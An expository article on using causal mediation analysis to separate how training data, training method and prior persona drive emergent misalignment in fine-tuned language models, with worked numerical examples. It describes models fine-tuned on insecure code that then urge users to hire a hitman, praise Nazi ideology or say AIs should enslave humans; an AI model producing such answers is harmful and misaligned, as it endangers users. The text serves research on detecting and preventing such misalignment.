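# Causal mediation analysis of fine-tuning: separating the effects of data, training method and prior persona on out-of-distribution behavior

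## Narrow fine-tuning, broad changes in behavior, and the parts of a causal explanation

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular job, such as writing code or answering medical questions. It usually uses a small dataset about one subject, but it can also cause spillover, which is a change in the model's behavior on prompts outside that subject, sometimes far outside it.

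Causal mediation analysis uses statistical methods to divide the effect of a cause among the pathways that carry it. Epidemiologists use these methods, for example, to estimate how much of a treatment's benefit comes through a particular bodily change. Applied to fine-tuning, they might show how much of a spillover comes from the training data, the training method, and the character the model already had. Whether they can do so depends on the causal role of each factor, and the three do not all play the same role.

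### The original finding

The best-known case of spillover involves OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning the model on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. The result was first released as a preprint in February 2025. Each training example paired an ordinary request for code with a reply that contained only code with a security vulnerability. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the reply also makes the file accessible to every user of the machine, with no comment pointing out the flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out coding requests, as expected from the data.

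The model's answers to questions unrelated to code had changed too. It suggested that a bored user search the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might cause wooziness, and that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman. Other answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave humans. Over eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset.

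The model typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with such requests did comply, but they did not misbehave nearly as broadly. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had openly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance for teaching.

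The size of the effect varies a good deal with the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues report about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and almost nothing for weaker models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original work found 20% on its 8 selected questions but only 6% on a pre-registered set of 48, and so reports every rate with its question set. If one study reports 20% and another 6%, the models may therefore not differ.

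### How answers become a misalignment rate

Researchers sample many answers to each question and have a second language model, the judge, score them. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* uses GPT-4o as the judge and prints its full instructions in the supplementary information. The judge is given the question and the answer and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer accords with human values. It rates coherence on the same scale under a separate prompt, which specifies that a mean or incorrect answer can still be fully coherent. Each final score is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50, which keeps garbled text from being counted.

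The misalignment rate is the share of sampled answers that meet both conditions, but studies divide by different totals. Betley and colleagues divide by coherent answers only, while Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, divide by all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, the misalignment rate was 6.6% of coherent answers and 4.8% of all answers.

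The choice of denominator matters for a causal comparison because fine-tuning can itself make a model less coherent. Suppose two fine-tuned models each give 10 coherent misaligned answers out of 100, and one of them also gives 40 incoherent answers. Both have a misalignment rate of 10% if we divide by all answers, but the less coherent model's rate rises to about 17% if we divide by coherent answers only, even though it gave no more misaligned answers than the other.

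The threshold of 30 also has a drawback. Nadaf's judge, a version of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a rate with a cutoff at 30 mostly reflects how often the judge gave one particular score. Large differences are still detectable with such coarse scores, but small ones may not be. Different judges do tend to agree with one another, however. Drake and Eberstadt compared their judge with GPT-4o on 678 answers, and the two gave the same verdict on misalignment for 97.8% of them.

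### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce some quantity, and that quantity is the training objective. In supervised fine-tuning the objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the replies in the dataset. For a request x with reply y, the loss is

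L(θ) = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1); θ),

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, follow this usual practice and compute no loss on the user's side of the conversation.

This formula has no term for the model's answers to questions about boredom or husbands. Many different settings of the weights could make insecure code equally probable, and so have the same training loss, while giving quite different answers to everything else. Which setting the model ends up with depends on other features of the run, including the starting weights and how the training method updates them. A full list of the training examples therefore does not by itself explain a spillover.

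While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Nadaf studied, has 48 layers, and each list has 5,120 entries. The model computes new activations for each prompt using weights that stay the same between prompts, so fine-tuning changes activations only by changing those weights. A direction in the activations is a fixed pattern across the 5,120 entries. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present, and can add or remove it while the model runs.

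Some directions appear to track character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. A persona here is the character, with its dispositions, that a model's answers express. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account of emergent misalignment in the same terms, in which pretraining leaves the model with latent directions for misaligned personas and fine-tuning on misaligned data amplifies them.

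Part of the evidence for that account comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every emergently misaligned model examined. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model's answers misaligned. Researchers measure personas in several ways, which need not agree, and the word "persona" also tends to blur two distinct parts of the account. The prior persona is the character and dispositions the model has before fine-tuning, and the persona shift is the change that fine-tuning produces in the model's internal representation of its character.

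### One model, trained two ways

Identifying what a fine-tune caused means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, introduces the idea with two patients. Zeus receives a heart transplant and dies five days later, but would have lived without it. Hera receives a transplant and lives, as she would have without it. The transplant had a causal effect on Zeus's survival but not on Hera's. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the individual effect is the difference between them.

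Nobody can observe both outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), for one patient. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers work around it by averaging over many patients, which lets them estimate E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] even though they can't estimate the difference for any single patient. This average difference in outcome between the exposure and its control is the total effect.

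Language models are much easier subjects because a researcher can copy a model's weights, fine-tune one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, and compare the results. Drake and Eberstadt did this, using the same starting weights, prompt template, batch size and number of steps in the runs they compared. Apart from the data, such runs differ only by chance, in the sampling of the answers and in details of training such as the order of the examples. Researchers therefore repeat the run under several random seeds. The treated unit is then a training run, and its outcome is the misalignment rate. The thousands of sampled answers are repeated measurements of that one outcome, so they cannot replace additional runs or starting models.

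*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) examines whether word co-occurrences in pretraining text affect a model's factual answers. It describes retraining on altered data as the classic test but rules it out as highly impractical for large pretraining corpora, so it uses a causal graph to estimate the effects from observational data. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to make the classic test practical. A LoRA run in Drake and Eberstadt's study took 750 steps on a single GPU.

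An experimenter must still say what the alternative is. *Causal Inference* notes that "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until one specifies both the dose and the comparison. The same is true of the effect of insecure code. The 20-point difference between the fine-tuned GPT-4o and the original includes any effects that all fine-tuning would have had. Comparing the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned on secure code removes those effects and leaves the effect of the insecurity. The two comparisons measure different effects, even though they give nearly the same result when the secure-code model, like the original, stays near zero.

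The textbook's warning about multiple versions of a treatment applies even more directly to fine-tuning. If Zeus would survive with one surgeon and die with another, then "the effect of a heart transplant" on Zeus has no single value. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. The misalignment rate was 3.4% with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. "Fine-tuning on insecure code" is therefore too vague to define the exposure, the cause under study. The definition has to specify both the dataset and the training method, including the objective, which weights training may change, and settings such as the learning rate.

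### Exposure, moderator and mediator

A causal graph records which variables affect which. The one for a fine-tune has five. The dataset D and the training method T together form the exposure. The prior persona is P, the persona shift is M, and the outcome Y is behavior outside the training domain. Arrows run from D and T to M, and from M to Y. Further arrows run from D and T straight to Y and stand for every route that bypasses the persona. P has arrows into M and into Y. No arrow runs from D or T into P, because no fine-tune can alter what the model was like before its first step. In the form of equations,

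M = g(D, T, P, U) and Y = f(D, T, P, M, U),

where U collects the chance elements of the run.

A vaccine trial has the same structure. The vaccine is the exposure, and the antibodies it triggers are a mediator. The patient's age at injection is a possible moderator rather than a mediator, because it may affect how well the vaccine works but the vaccine does not change it.

The prior persona, like age, is a baseline variable that may moderate the effect of a treatment, in this case fine-tuning. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* uses Kraemer and colleagues' definition of a moderator as a variable measured at baseline that interacts with the treatment to change the outcome. A baseline variable that affects the outcome without such an interaction is only a predictor. Suppose the same fine-tuning raises a cautious model's misalignment rate from 0%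 to 20% and a more reckless model's from 7% to 27%. The reckless model ends up worse, but fine-tuning added 20 percentage points to each, so the starting persona predicted the outcome without moderating the effect. If the reckless model's rate had risen from 7% to 45% instead, the persona would have moderated the effect.

Whether the prior persona matters more for one model than for another can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 2% to 10% differ in percentage points (4 versus 8), but both are fivefold increases, so anyone making this comparison needs to state the scale.

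The persona shift corresponds to the antibodies. It arises after the exposure has begun and before the model answers test questions, so it is a candidate mediator. To be an actual mediator, it must also change the outcome, and a shift could in principle accompany the misbehavior without contributing to it. The steering result from Wang and colleagues is evidence against that possibility, because moving the feature in a model without the narrow fine-tuning changed the model's behavior. The result doesn't establish how much of a real fine-tune's effect occurs through the persona shift.

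The same internal structure can be both a moderator and a mediator. Nadaf extracted a persona subspace, a small set of directions, from a model before any harmful fine-tuning and argues that the fine-tuning then uses it. The subspace's presence at the start is part of the prior persona, while the change in activations along it during training is a persona shift. Researchers who find the subspace in the model before fine-tuning learn about a possible moderator, but they have to intervene on the change in activations to learn anything about mediation.

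### Two questions in one

How much of a spillover is due to the data, the objective and the persona is really two questions. One is the factorial question of how the outcome changes when an experimenter varies each ingredient of the run. Zhang and colleagues organize their study around such ingredients, which they call training dynamics, model priors and data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) likewise varies the subject and task of the training examples and, in separate experiments, the method. Experimenters can answer a factorial question just by running more fine-tunes, without looking inside the model.

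Even so, the answers need not be shares that add up to the whole effect. Drake and Eberstadt's two runs on insecure code are an example. Assume that the rate after secure code is zero, which is close to the 0.1% they measured in a related LoRA run. Starting from the 3.4% under LoRA, changing the dataset removes 3.4 points and changing the method removes 3.1. These sum to 6.5 points, nearly twice the effect, because most of the effect required both the dataset and the method. Changing either one removes that part, so both subtractions count the same points. Drake and Eberstadt accordingly attribute the risk to the interaction of dataset, method and capacity. Researchers can report such an interaction, but any rule for dividing it among those factors is a convention.

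The other question is about mediation. For a given contrast between exposures, such as insecure versus secure code under a single training method, how much of the resulting difference in behavior passes through the persona shift? The natural direct and indirect effects make this question precise. Running more ordinary fine-tunes cannot answer it, because the dataset and method determine how much the persona shifts in each one. The researcher has to intervene on the shift separately or rely on assumptions about how it behaves.

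Because the questions differ, their answers need not add up to 100%. The insecure code could cause all of a 20-point difference while the whole effect passes through the persona shift, just as a vaccine can cause all of a patient's protection while antibodies provide all of it. A statement such as "60% data, 40% persona" treats a cause and one of its own effects as separate contributions. If "persona" means the prior persona, the statement is wrong for a different reason, because a moderator changes the size of an effect and does not carry a portion of it. One can sensibly ask whether the total effect, or the portion that passes through the shift, differs between starting models with different prior personas.

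### When the model writes its own training data

The graph assumes that the dataset exists before training begins, which is true of supervised fine-tuning on a fixed file of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) explains that such methods are called on-policy because the model generates the attempts and then updates toward the successful ones. The training data at step t are therefore a sample from the model at step t. They depend on the prior persona from the first step onward and on the persona shift from every later step, and they cause further shift. This adds arrows from P and M back into D in the graph.

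Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. They trained both the ordinary model and a "helpful-only" version without safety training, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. Their supervised fine-tunes of GPT-4o showed no such gap between the two kinds of starting model. They hypothesize that the initial model's behavior matters more under on-policy methods. This is plausible because a model that readily gives malicious answers produces more of them for the grader to reward. But the experiments differed in both underlying model and training method, so the comparison cannot confirm the hypothesis by itself.

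On-policy distillation has the same loop as reinforcement learning. Askin and colleagues studied this method, in which a student model writes its own responses and a teacher model supplies only the likelihoods of the tokens the student chose. Misalignment passed from teacher to student there too, although the student never trained on the teacher's text.

Under any of these methods, an experimenter can no longer train different starting models on the same data. The prompts, the grader and the algorithm can stay the same from run to run, and these properly make up the exposure. The answers are a product of training, so they lie on the pathway between exposure and outcome, alongside the persona shift. A researcher can hold the answers fixed by saving them from one run and training other models on them, but that is supervised fine-tuning on text that another model wrote, which is a different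 exposure from the one under study.

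## Natural direct and indirect effects, with a worked example

The mediation question is how much of a fine-tune's effect passes through the persona shift. Answering it requires a definition of "passes through" that still works when the exposure and the mediator strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Researchers in epidemiology and computer science developed one between 1986 and 2001. It gives more than one answer, and the answers can differ widely.

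### Keeping the mediator the same

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives a medical example. A drug treats a disease but gives some patients headaches. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug is the exposure A, the aspirin is the mediator M, and recovery is the outcome Y. Y(a, m) is the outcome a patient would have if a doctor set the drug to a (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug) and the aspirin to m.

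The direct effect is what the drug does while the aspirin stays the same, but "the same" has more than one meaning. It could mean that every patient takes one fixed amount, m. This gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)].

Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace this contrast to a 1986 paper by Robins. The contrast has a separate value for each m, so a drug could have a large controlled direct effect with aspirin and none without it. A doctor deciding whether patients on the drug should also take aspirin needs these values.

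If a manufacturer instead removed the headaches the drug causes, patients would take as much aspirin as they take without the drug. This amount varies, since some people get headaches for other reasons. Let M(0) be the amount a particular patient would take without the drug, and M(1) the amount with it. The manufacturer wants to know Y(1, M(0)), the patient's outcome on the drug with the aspirin intake they would have had off it. This is called a nested counterfactual because one hypothetical quantity sits inside another. In general, Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome under exposure a with the mediator at its value under exposure a'. When a = a', it is the ordinary potential outcome, so Y(1, M(1)) = Y(1).

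James Robins and Sander Greenland brought this idea into epidemiology in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). They called the effect of the exposure with the mediator held at M(0) the pure direct effect. They also showed that randomizing the exposure does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If the exposure and the mediator interact, even a trial that also randomizes a treatment to block the mediator cannot separate them. This is because Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a treated patient who takes as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated, and that amount can be observed only by leaving the patient untreated.

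Pearl adopted the definition and renamed it the natural direct effect, because each patient's mediator keeps the value it would naturally have had. The indirect effect had seemed harder to define. A researcher can block the path through aspirin by fixing each patient's aspirin intake, but can't fix any variable that would block the direct path and leave the other one open. For this reason, Pearl's textbook had dismissed the indirect effect a year earlier as having no operational meaning. With nested counterfactuals, it can be defined as the change in outcome if researchers withheld the drug but gave each patient the aspirin they would have taken on it.

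### Two ways to divide the total effect

Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for this patient. The drug then cures the patient, so its total effect is 1. The drug would not work without the aspirin, so the natural direct effect is 0. The aspirin would not work without the drug, so the indirect effect as Pearl defines it is also 0. The drug cures the patient by leading them to take aspirin and then working together with it, and neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes a cure that needs both steps.

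To make the parts add up, we have to put such a cure on one side or the other. One decomposition counts it as indirect:

- pure direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- total indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The other counts it as direct:

- total direct effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(1))]
- pure indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The two effects in each pair sum to the total effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], because their shared term cancels. For Pearl's patient, the first pair gives a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1, and the second gives a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0.

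The two decompositions agree when the exposure and the mediator do not interact on the additive scale, and otherwise they generally differ (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026, *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*). In a linear model without interaction, the controlled direct effect also equals the other direct effects. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, this is why the older literature on linear models never had to distinguish the controlled from the pure direct effect.

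Authors differ on which members of these pairs they call "natural". Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect, but *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses the same name for the total indirect effect. Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are both pure, so their sum can be less than the total effect, as it is for the patient above. A reported NIE therefore needs to specify whether the exposure was present or absent while the mediator changed.

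### The mediation formula

The definitions involve outcomes that nobody can observe, but under certain assumptions a researcher can compute their averages from ordinary data. The most disputed of these is cross-world independence, the assumption that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a') even though a and a' cannot both happen to one unit. If the assumptions hold, then

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ_m E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a').

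The formula takes the average outcome for each value of the mediator under one exposure, and weights it by how often that value occurs under the other. Substituting it into the definition of the pure direct effect gives what Pearl calls the mediation formula:

pure direct effect = Σ_m {E[Y | A = 1, M = m] − E[Y | A = 0, M = m]} × P(M = m | A = 0).

The term in braces is the controlled direct effect at m. The pure direct effect is thus an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is under the control. The pure indirect effect instead keeps the outcomes at their control values and changes the weights:

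pure indirect effect = Σ_m E[Y | A = 0, M = m] × {P(M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0)}.

If baseline variables, such as the starting model, affect both the mediator and the outcome, the researcher applies these formulas within each group of fine-tunes that share the same values of those variables, then averages the results over the groups.

### A fine-tune with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Let A be 1 for a fine-tune on bad data and 0 for its matched control, which uses harmless data and the same training method. Let M be 1 if the misaligned persona is active after training and 0 otherwise. Real persona shifts come in degrees, but using two values keeps the arithmetic short. The outcome Y is the run's misalignment rate.

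Suppose the persona is active after 5% of control runs and 60% of runs on bad data. The mean misalignment rates Y(a, m) are as follows.

| | Persona inactive (m = 0) | Persona active (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Control data (a = 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Bad data (a = 1) | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Suppose also that the assumptions behind the mediation formula hold. The average rate after control training is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010. After training on bad data it is 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.248. The total effect is the difference, 23.8 percentage points.

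The decompositions also require the two mixed cases. With bad data but the persona active as often as under control data, the average rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039. With control data but the persona active as often as under bad data, the average rate is 0.40 × 0 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.120. A second table lists all four averages.

| | Persona as under control, M(0) | Persona as under bad data, M(1) |
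|---|---|---|
| Control data (a = 0) | 0.010 | 0.120 |
| Bad data (a = 1) | 0.039 | 0.248 |

Moving down this table changes the data but not the persona, so it is a direct effect. Moving right changes only the persona, so it is an indirect effect. The total effect is the change from the top left cell to the bottom right, which we can reach by moving down then right, or right then down.

If we go down first, the pure direct effect is 0.039 − 0.010 = 0.029 and the total indirect effect is 0.248 − 0.039 = 0.209, so the persona shift mediates 0.209/0.238, or 88%, of the total effect. If we go right first, the pure indirect effect is 0.120 − 0.010 = 0.110 and the total direct effect is 0.248 − 0.120 = 0.128, so the persona shift mediates only 0.110/0.238, or 46%. Both percentages are correct, so two analysts could report different ones from the same runs.

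### Where the gap comes from

The two routes disagree because the persona does more harm after bad data. An active persona adds 0.20 to the misalignment rate of a control run, but 0.38 (from 0.02 to 0.40) to the rate of a run on bad data. This might happen if, say, the bad data also weakened the model's refusals, so that a misaligned persona showed in more of its answers. The difference between 0.38 and 0.20 is the exposure-mediator interaction:

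Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 0.40 − 0.02 − 0.20 + 0 = 0.18.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a four-way decomposition that shows the interaction separately. It divides the total effect into parts that involve mediation, interaction, both or neither, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets it out in general form. In the example, bad data raise the probability of an active persona by 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, and the total effect divides into the following parts.

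| Component | Involves | Calculation | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at m = 0 | neither | 0.02 − 0 | 0.020 | 8% |
| Reference interaction | interaction only | 0.18 × 0.05 | 0.009 | 4% |
| Mediated interaction | both | 0.18 × 0.55 | 0.099 | 42% |
| Pure indirect effect | mediation only | 0.20 × 0.55 | 0.110 | 46% |

The controlled direct effect is the harm that bad data do when the persona is inactive. The reference interaction is the extra harm they do in the 5% of runs where the persona would have been active even without them. These two add up to the pure direct effect, 0.029. The pure indirect effect is the harm that the persona shift would do without the bad data.

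The two decompositions differ by the mediated interaction, 0.099, which arises because bad data make the persona active more often and also make an active persona more harmful. In the first decomposition, it is part of the indirect effect, giving a total indirect effect of 0.110 + 0.099 = 0.209. In the second, it is part of the direct effect, giving a total direct effect of 0.029 + 0.099 = 0.128. More runs would make the estimate of 0.099 more precise, but could not show whether it should count as direct or indirect. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that analysts often treat this component as a statistical nuisance, and argue that it can carry important clinical information. It would also be informative about a fine-tune, because a large value means that the same persona shift is less dangerous in a model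 without the harmful training.

The first two rows of the table also depend on which mediator value we choose as the reference. If we choose m = 1 instead, the controlled direct effect becomes 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 and the reference interaction becomes −0.171. Their sum is still 0.029, and the last two rows do not change.

The traditional approach to mediation multiplies the exposure's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* notes that this assumes the exposure and mediator do not interact. Suppose we fit a linear regression without an interaction term to equal numbers of control and bad-data runs from the example. The regression combines the persona's two effects, 0.20 and 0.38, into a single estimate of about 0.35. The indirect effect is then 0.55 × 0.35, or about 0.19, and the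 proportion mediated is 81%. This percentage matches neither decomposition, and the regression output would not show that the two decompositions disagree.

### What "proportion mediated" means

The proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, and it has two values in the example. The 88% is the share of the effect that would disappear if the model were trained on the bad data but its persona stayed as it would have been under the control data. This roughly measures how necessary the persona shift is to the effect. The 46% is the share that would appear if the model were trained on the control data but its persona shifted as it does under the bad data, which roughly measures how sufficient the shift is by itself. Experiments that block a persona shift during harmful training provide evidence about the first value, and experiments that induce one without the harmful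 data provide evidence about the second. If blocking the shift removes most of the misalignment but inducing it reproduces only half, both results may be right.

Both percentages are shares of the total effect, not of training runs. If bad data never switch the persona off, they switch it on in 55% of runs, and the entire indirect effect comes from those runs. The total indirect effect is 0.55 × 0.38 = 0.209, which is 88% of the total effect, even though the other 45% of runs contribute nothing to the indirect effect. The 88% is also not the probability that the persona shift caused the misalignment in a given run.

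The proportion mediated also differs from the share of harm that we could prevent by controlling the mediator. Robins and Greenland showed that researchers can estimate the preventable share even when they cannot separate direct and indirect effects. If we kept the persona inactive in every run, bad data would raise the misalignment rate by 0.02 instead of 0.238, a 92% reduction. This figure is useful to a developer deciding whether to suppress the persona, but it includes the reference interaction, which is not mediated.

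Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, warn for this reason against defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus a controlled direct effect. Suppose the bad data had no influence on the persona, which was active in 5% of runs either way. The total effect would be 0.029. Subtracting the controlled direct effect at m = 0 would give an indirect effect of 0.009, and subtracting the one at m = 1 would give −0.171, although the correct value is zero.

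The mediated share also depends on the scale. Steen and Vansteelandt show that on the ratio scale the direct and indirect effects multiply instead of adding. In the example, bad data multiply the misalignment rate by 24.8. The first decomposition splits this into a direct factor of 3.9 and an indirect factor of 6.4, and the second into a direct factor of 2.1 and an indirect factor of 12. Taking logarithms to turn these factors into shares, the persona shift mediates 58% of the effect by the first decomposition and 77% by the second. This reverses the order on the additive scale, where the first decomposition gave the larger mediated share.

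Studies of the same question can also estimate different proportions mediated because they differ in population and method. *Method for Evaluating Multiple Mediators* attributes about 18% of the association between a genetic variant and lung cancer to the path through smoking alone, whereas an earlier study found about 5%. The earlier study included people who had never smoked, while the later one included only people who had. The later study also modeled chronic lung disease as a second mediator and measured the proportion differently. Likewise, a proportion mediated estimated for one set of starting models may not hold for another.

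The proportion mediated can't be read as a proportion when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl describes a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis, so its direct effect is harmful while its indirect effect is protective. The same could happen in fine-tuning. Suppose, again with invented numbers and no interaction, that a dataset raises the misalignment rate by 0.15 through the persona shift but lowers it by 0.05 directly, because it also teaches the model to refuse more often. The total effect is 0.10, and the proportion mediated is 150%. If the direct effect were −0.20 instead, the total would be −0.05 and the proportion would be −300%. Shellenberger (2024), in lecture slides for health researchers, therefore advises against using the proportion alone as evidence for or against mediation.

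If the direct effect were −0.15, the two effects would cancel and the proportion would be undefined. The fine-tune would cause no measured spillover on average, but it would still have shifted the persona, and further training that undid the refusals could expose the misalignment.

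## What must hold before the two effects can be computed for a training run

The calculation with invented numbers assumed that the mediation formula applies. Steen and Vansteelandt derive the formula in three lines. Leaving out baseline variables,

p(Y(a, M(a')) = y) = Σ_m p(Y(a, m) = y, M(a') = m)

= Σ_m p(Y(a, m) = y) × p(M(a') = m)

= Σ_m p(Y = y | A = a, M = m) × p(M = m | A = a').

The first line groups the units by the mediator value they would have under a'. The second multiplies two probabilities, which is correct only if Y(a, m) and M(a') are independent. The last line replaces hypothetical quantities with observed ones, which requires consistency, positivity and no confounding. If any of these conditions fails, the formula still produces a number, but it may be a biased estimate of the natural effect.

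### Consistency

Consistency connects observations to potential outcomes. If A = a, then M = M(a), and if also M = m, then Y = Y(a, m). Consistency fails when a single value of the exposure or mediator covers several states that have different effects. *A Tale of Three Frameworks* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) cites the classic example of obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, as a cause of heart disease. People can get below 30 through diet, exercise, surgery or illness, and these would not benefit the heart equally.

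A fully specified fine-tune meets the consistency condition for the exposure. The condition is harder to meet for the mediator, the persona coordinate, which is the amount of a persona direction present in a model's activations. Like obesity, a high coordinate can come about in different ways. Training might have raised it, or a researcher might have added the direction while the model was running, and consistency requires the same behavior in both cases.

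Researchers can also set an activation in several ways. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists four: zero, the average over many inputs, the value that results from adding noise to the input, and the value from some other input. It describes the last as probably the most principled, because the network itself produced every inserted value. The choice can matter a great deal, so "holding the persona down" can refer to interventions with different effects. Nadaf prevented misalignment by projecting persona directions out during training, but notes that Drake and Eberstadt increased it in one experiment by subtracting a persona direction.

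### Positivity

Positivity requires that P(A = a | X = x) > 0 and P(M = m | A = a, X = x) > 0 for all values of the exposure A, the mediator M and the baseline variables X. Otherwise the formula includes the average outcome of a group with no members.

In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) consider using a smoking cessation trial to predict heart attacks among people who switch to nicotine-free cigarettes. Everyone in the trial who smoked took in both nicotine and the other toxins, and everyone who quit took in neither. Nobody took in the other toxins alone, so any prediction depends on further assumptions about what each component does.

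An experimenter can give a language model any exposure, but cannot guarantee that different exposures will produce overlapping persona shifts. If the persona in the invented example had been active after every bad-data run, no run would show what bad data do when the persona is inactive, and running more seeds would not help. Comparisons between training methods may have this problem. On one set of test questions, Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA moved Qwen2.5-32B toward the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved the same instruction-tuned model away from it. Mixing harmless examples into the bad data would produce intermediate shifts, but it would also change the exposure being studied.

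A similar problem arises when an exposure is continuous, like the learning rate. *Multiply Robust Causal Mediation Analysis with Continuous Treatments* (Xu, Sani and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing only exposure levels with enough data near them, because otherwise a few observations can dominate the estimate.

Fixing the random seed makes the overlap worse. With the same starting weights, data, method and seed, a run should come out the same way each time, so the persona shift has only one possible value for that seed under each exposure. This is ideal for measuring a total effect, because the researcher can observe both of the seed's potential outcomes, but it doesn't show what a different shift would have done. To apply the mediation formula, researchers have to let the seed vary, and even then the shift may not vary enough.

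### Confounding of the exposure

The exposure must be independent of the potential mediators and outcomes, given the baseline variables: M(a) ⊥ A | X and Y(a, m) ⊥ A | X, where ⊥ means "is independent of". This can fail in a job-training program. *A Tale of Three Frameworks* describes how people with more education or motivation may be more likely to enroll, and also more likely to find work whether they enroll or not.

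A computer experiment avoids this problem because a researcher can train two copies of the same model, which start with no differences to balance, whereas random assignment in a trial balances motivation between the groups only on average. One training run also doesn't affect another's outcome, but vaccinating one person can protect their neighbors. Comparisons between fine-tuned models that other people have released can still have this problem, since a developer who chose a different dataset may also have chosen a different starting model or learning rate.

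### Confounding of the mediator and the outcome

Among units with the same exposure and covariates X, the mediator must be as good as random: Y(a, m) ⊥ M | A = a, X. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, point out that randomizing the exposure does not guarantee this, because it does not randomize the mediator.

Ding and VanderWeele use the example of genetic variants that may cause lung cancer partly by making people smoke more. A published analysis put the direct effect at a risk ratio of 1.72 and the indirect effect at 1.03. If people in dusty workplaces smoke more and the dust also causes cancer, the analysis would attribute some of the harm to the wrong path. Ding and VanderWeele calculate that a factor like dust could explain away the whole direct effect only if, among people who smoke equally, its risk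 ratios with cancer and with the genetic variants were both above 1.72 and at least one exceeded 2.83. Researchers could do the same calculation for a fine-tune.

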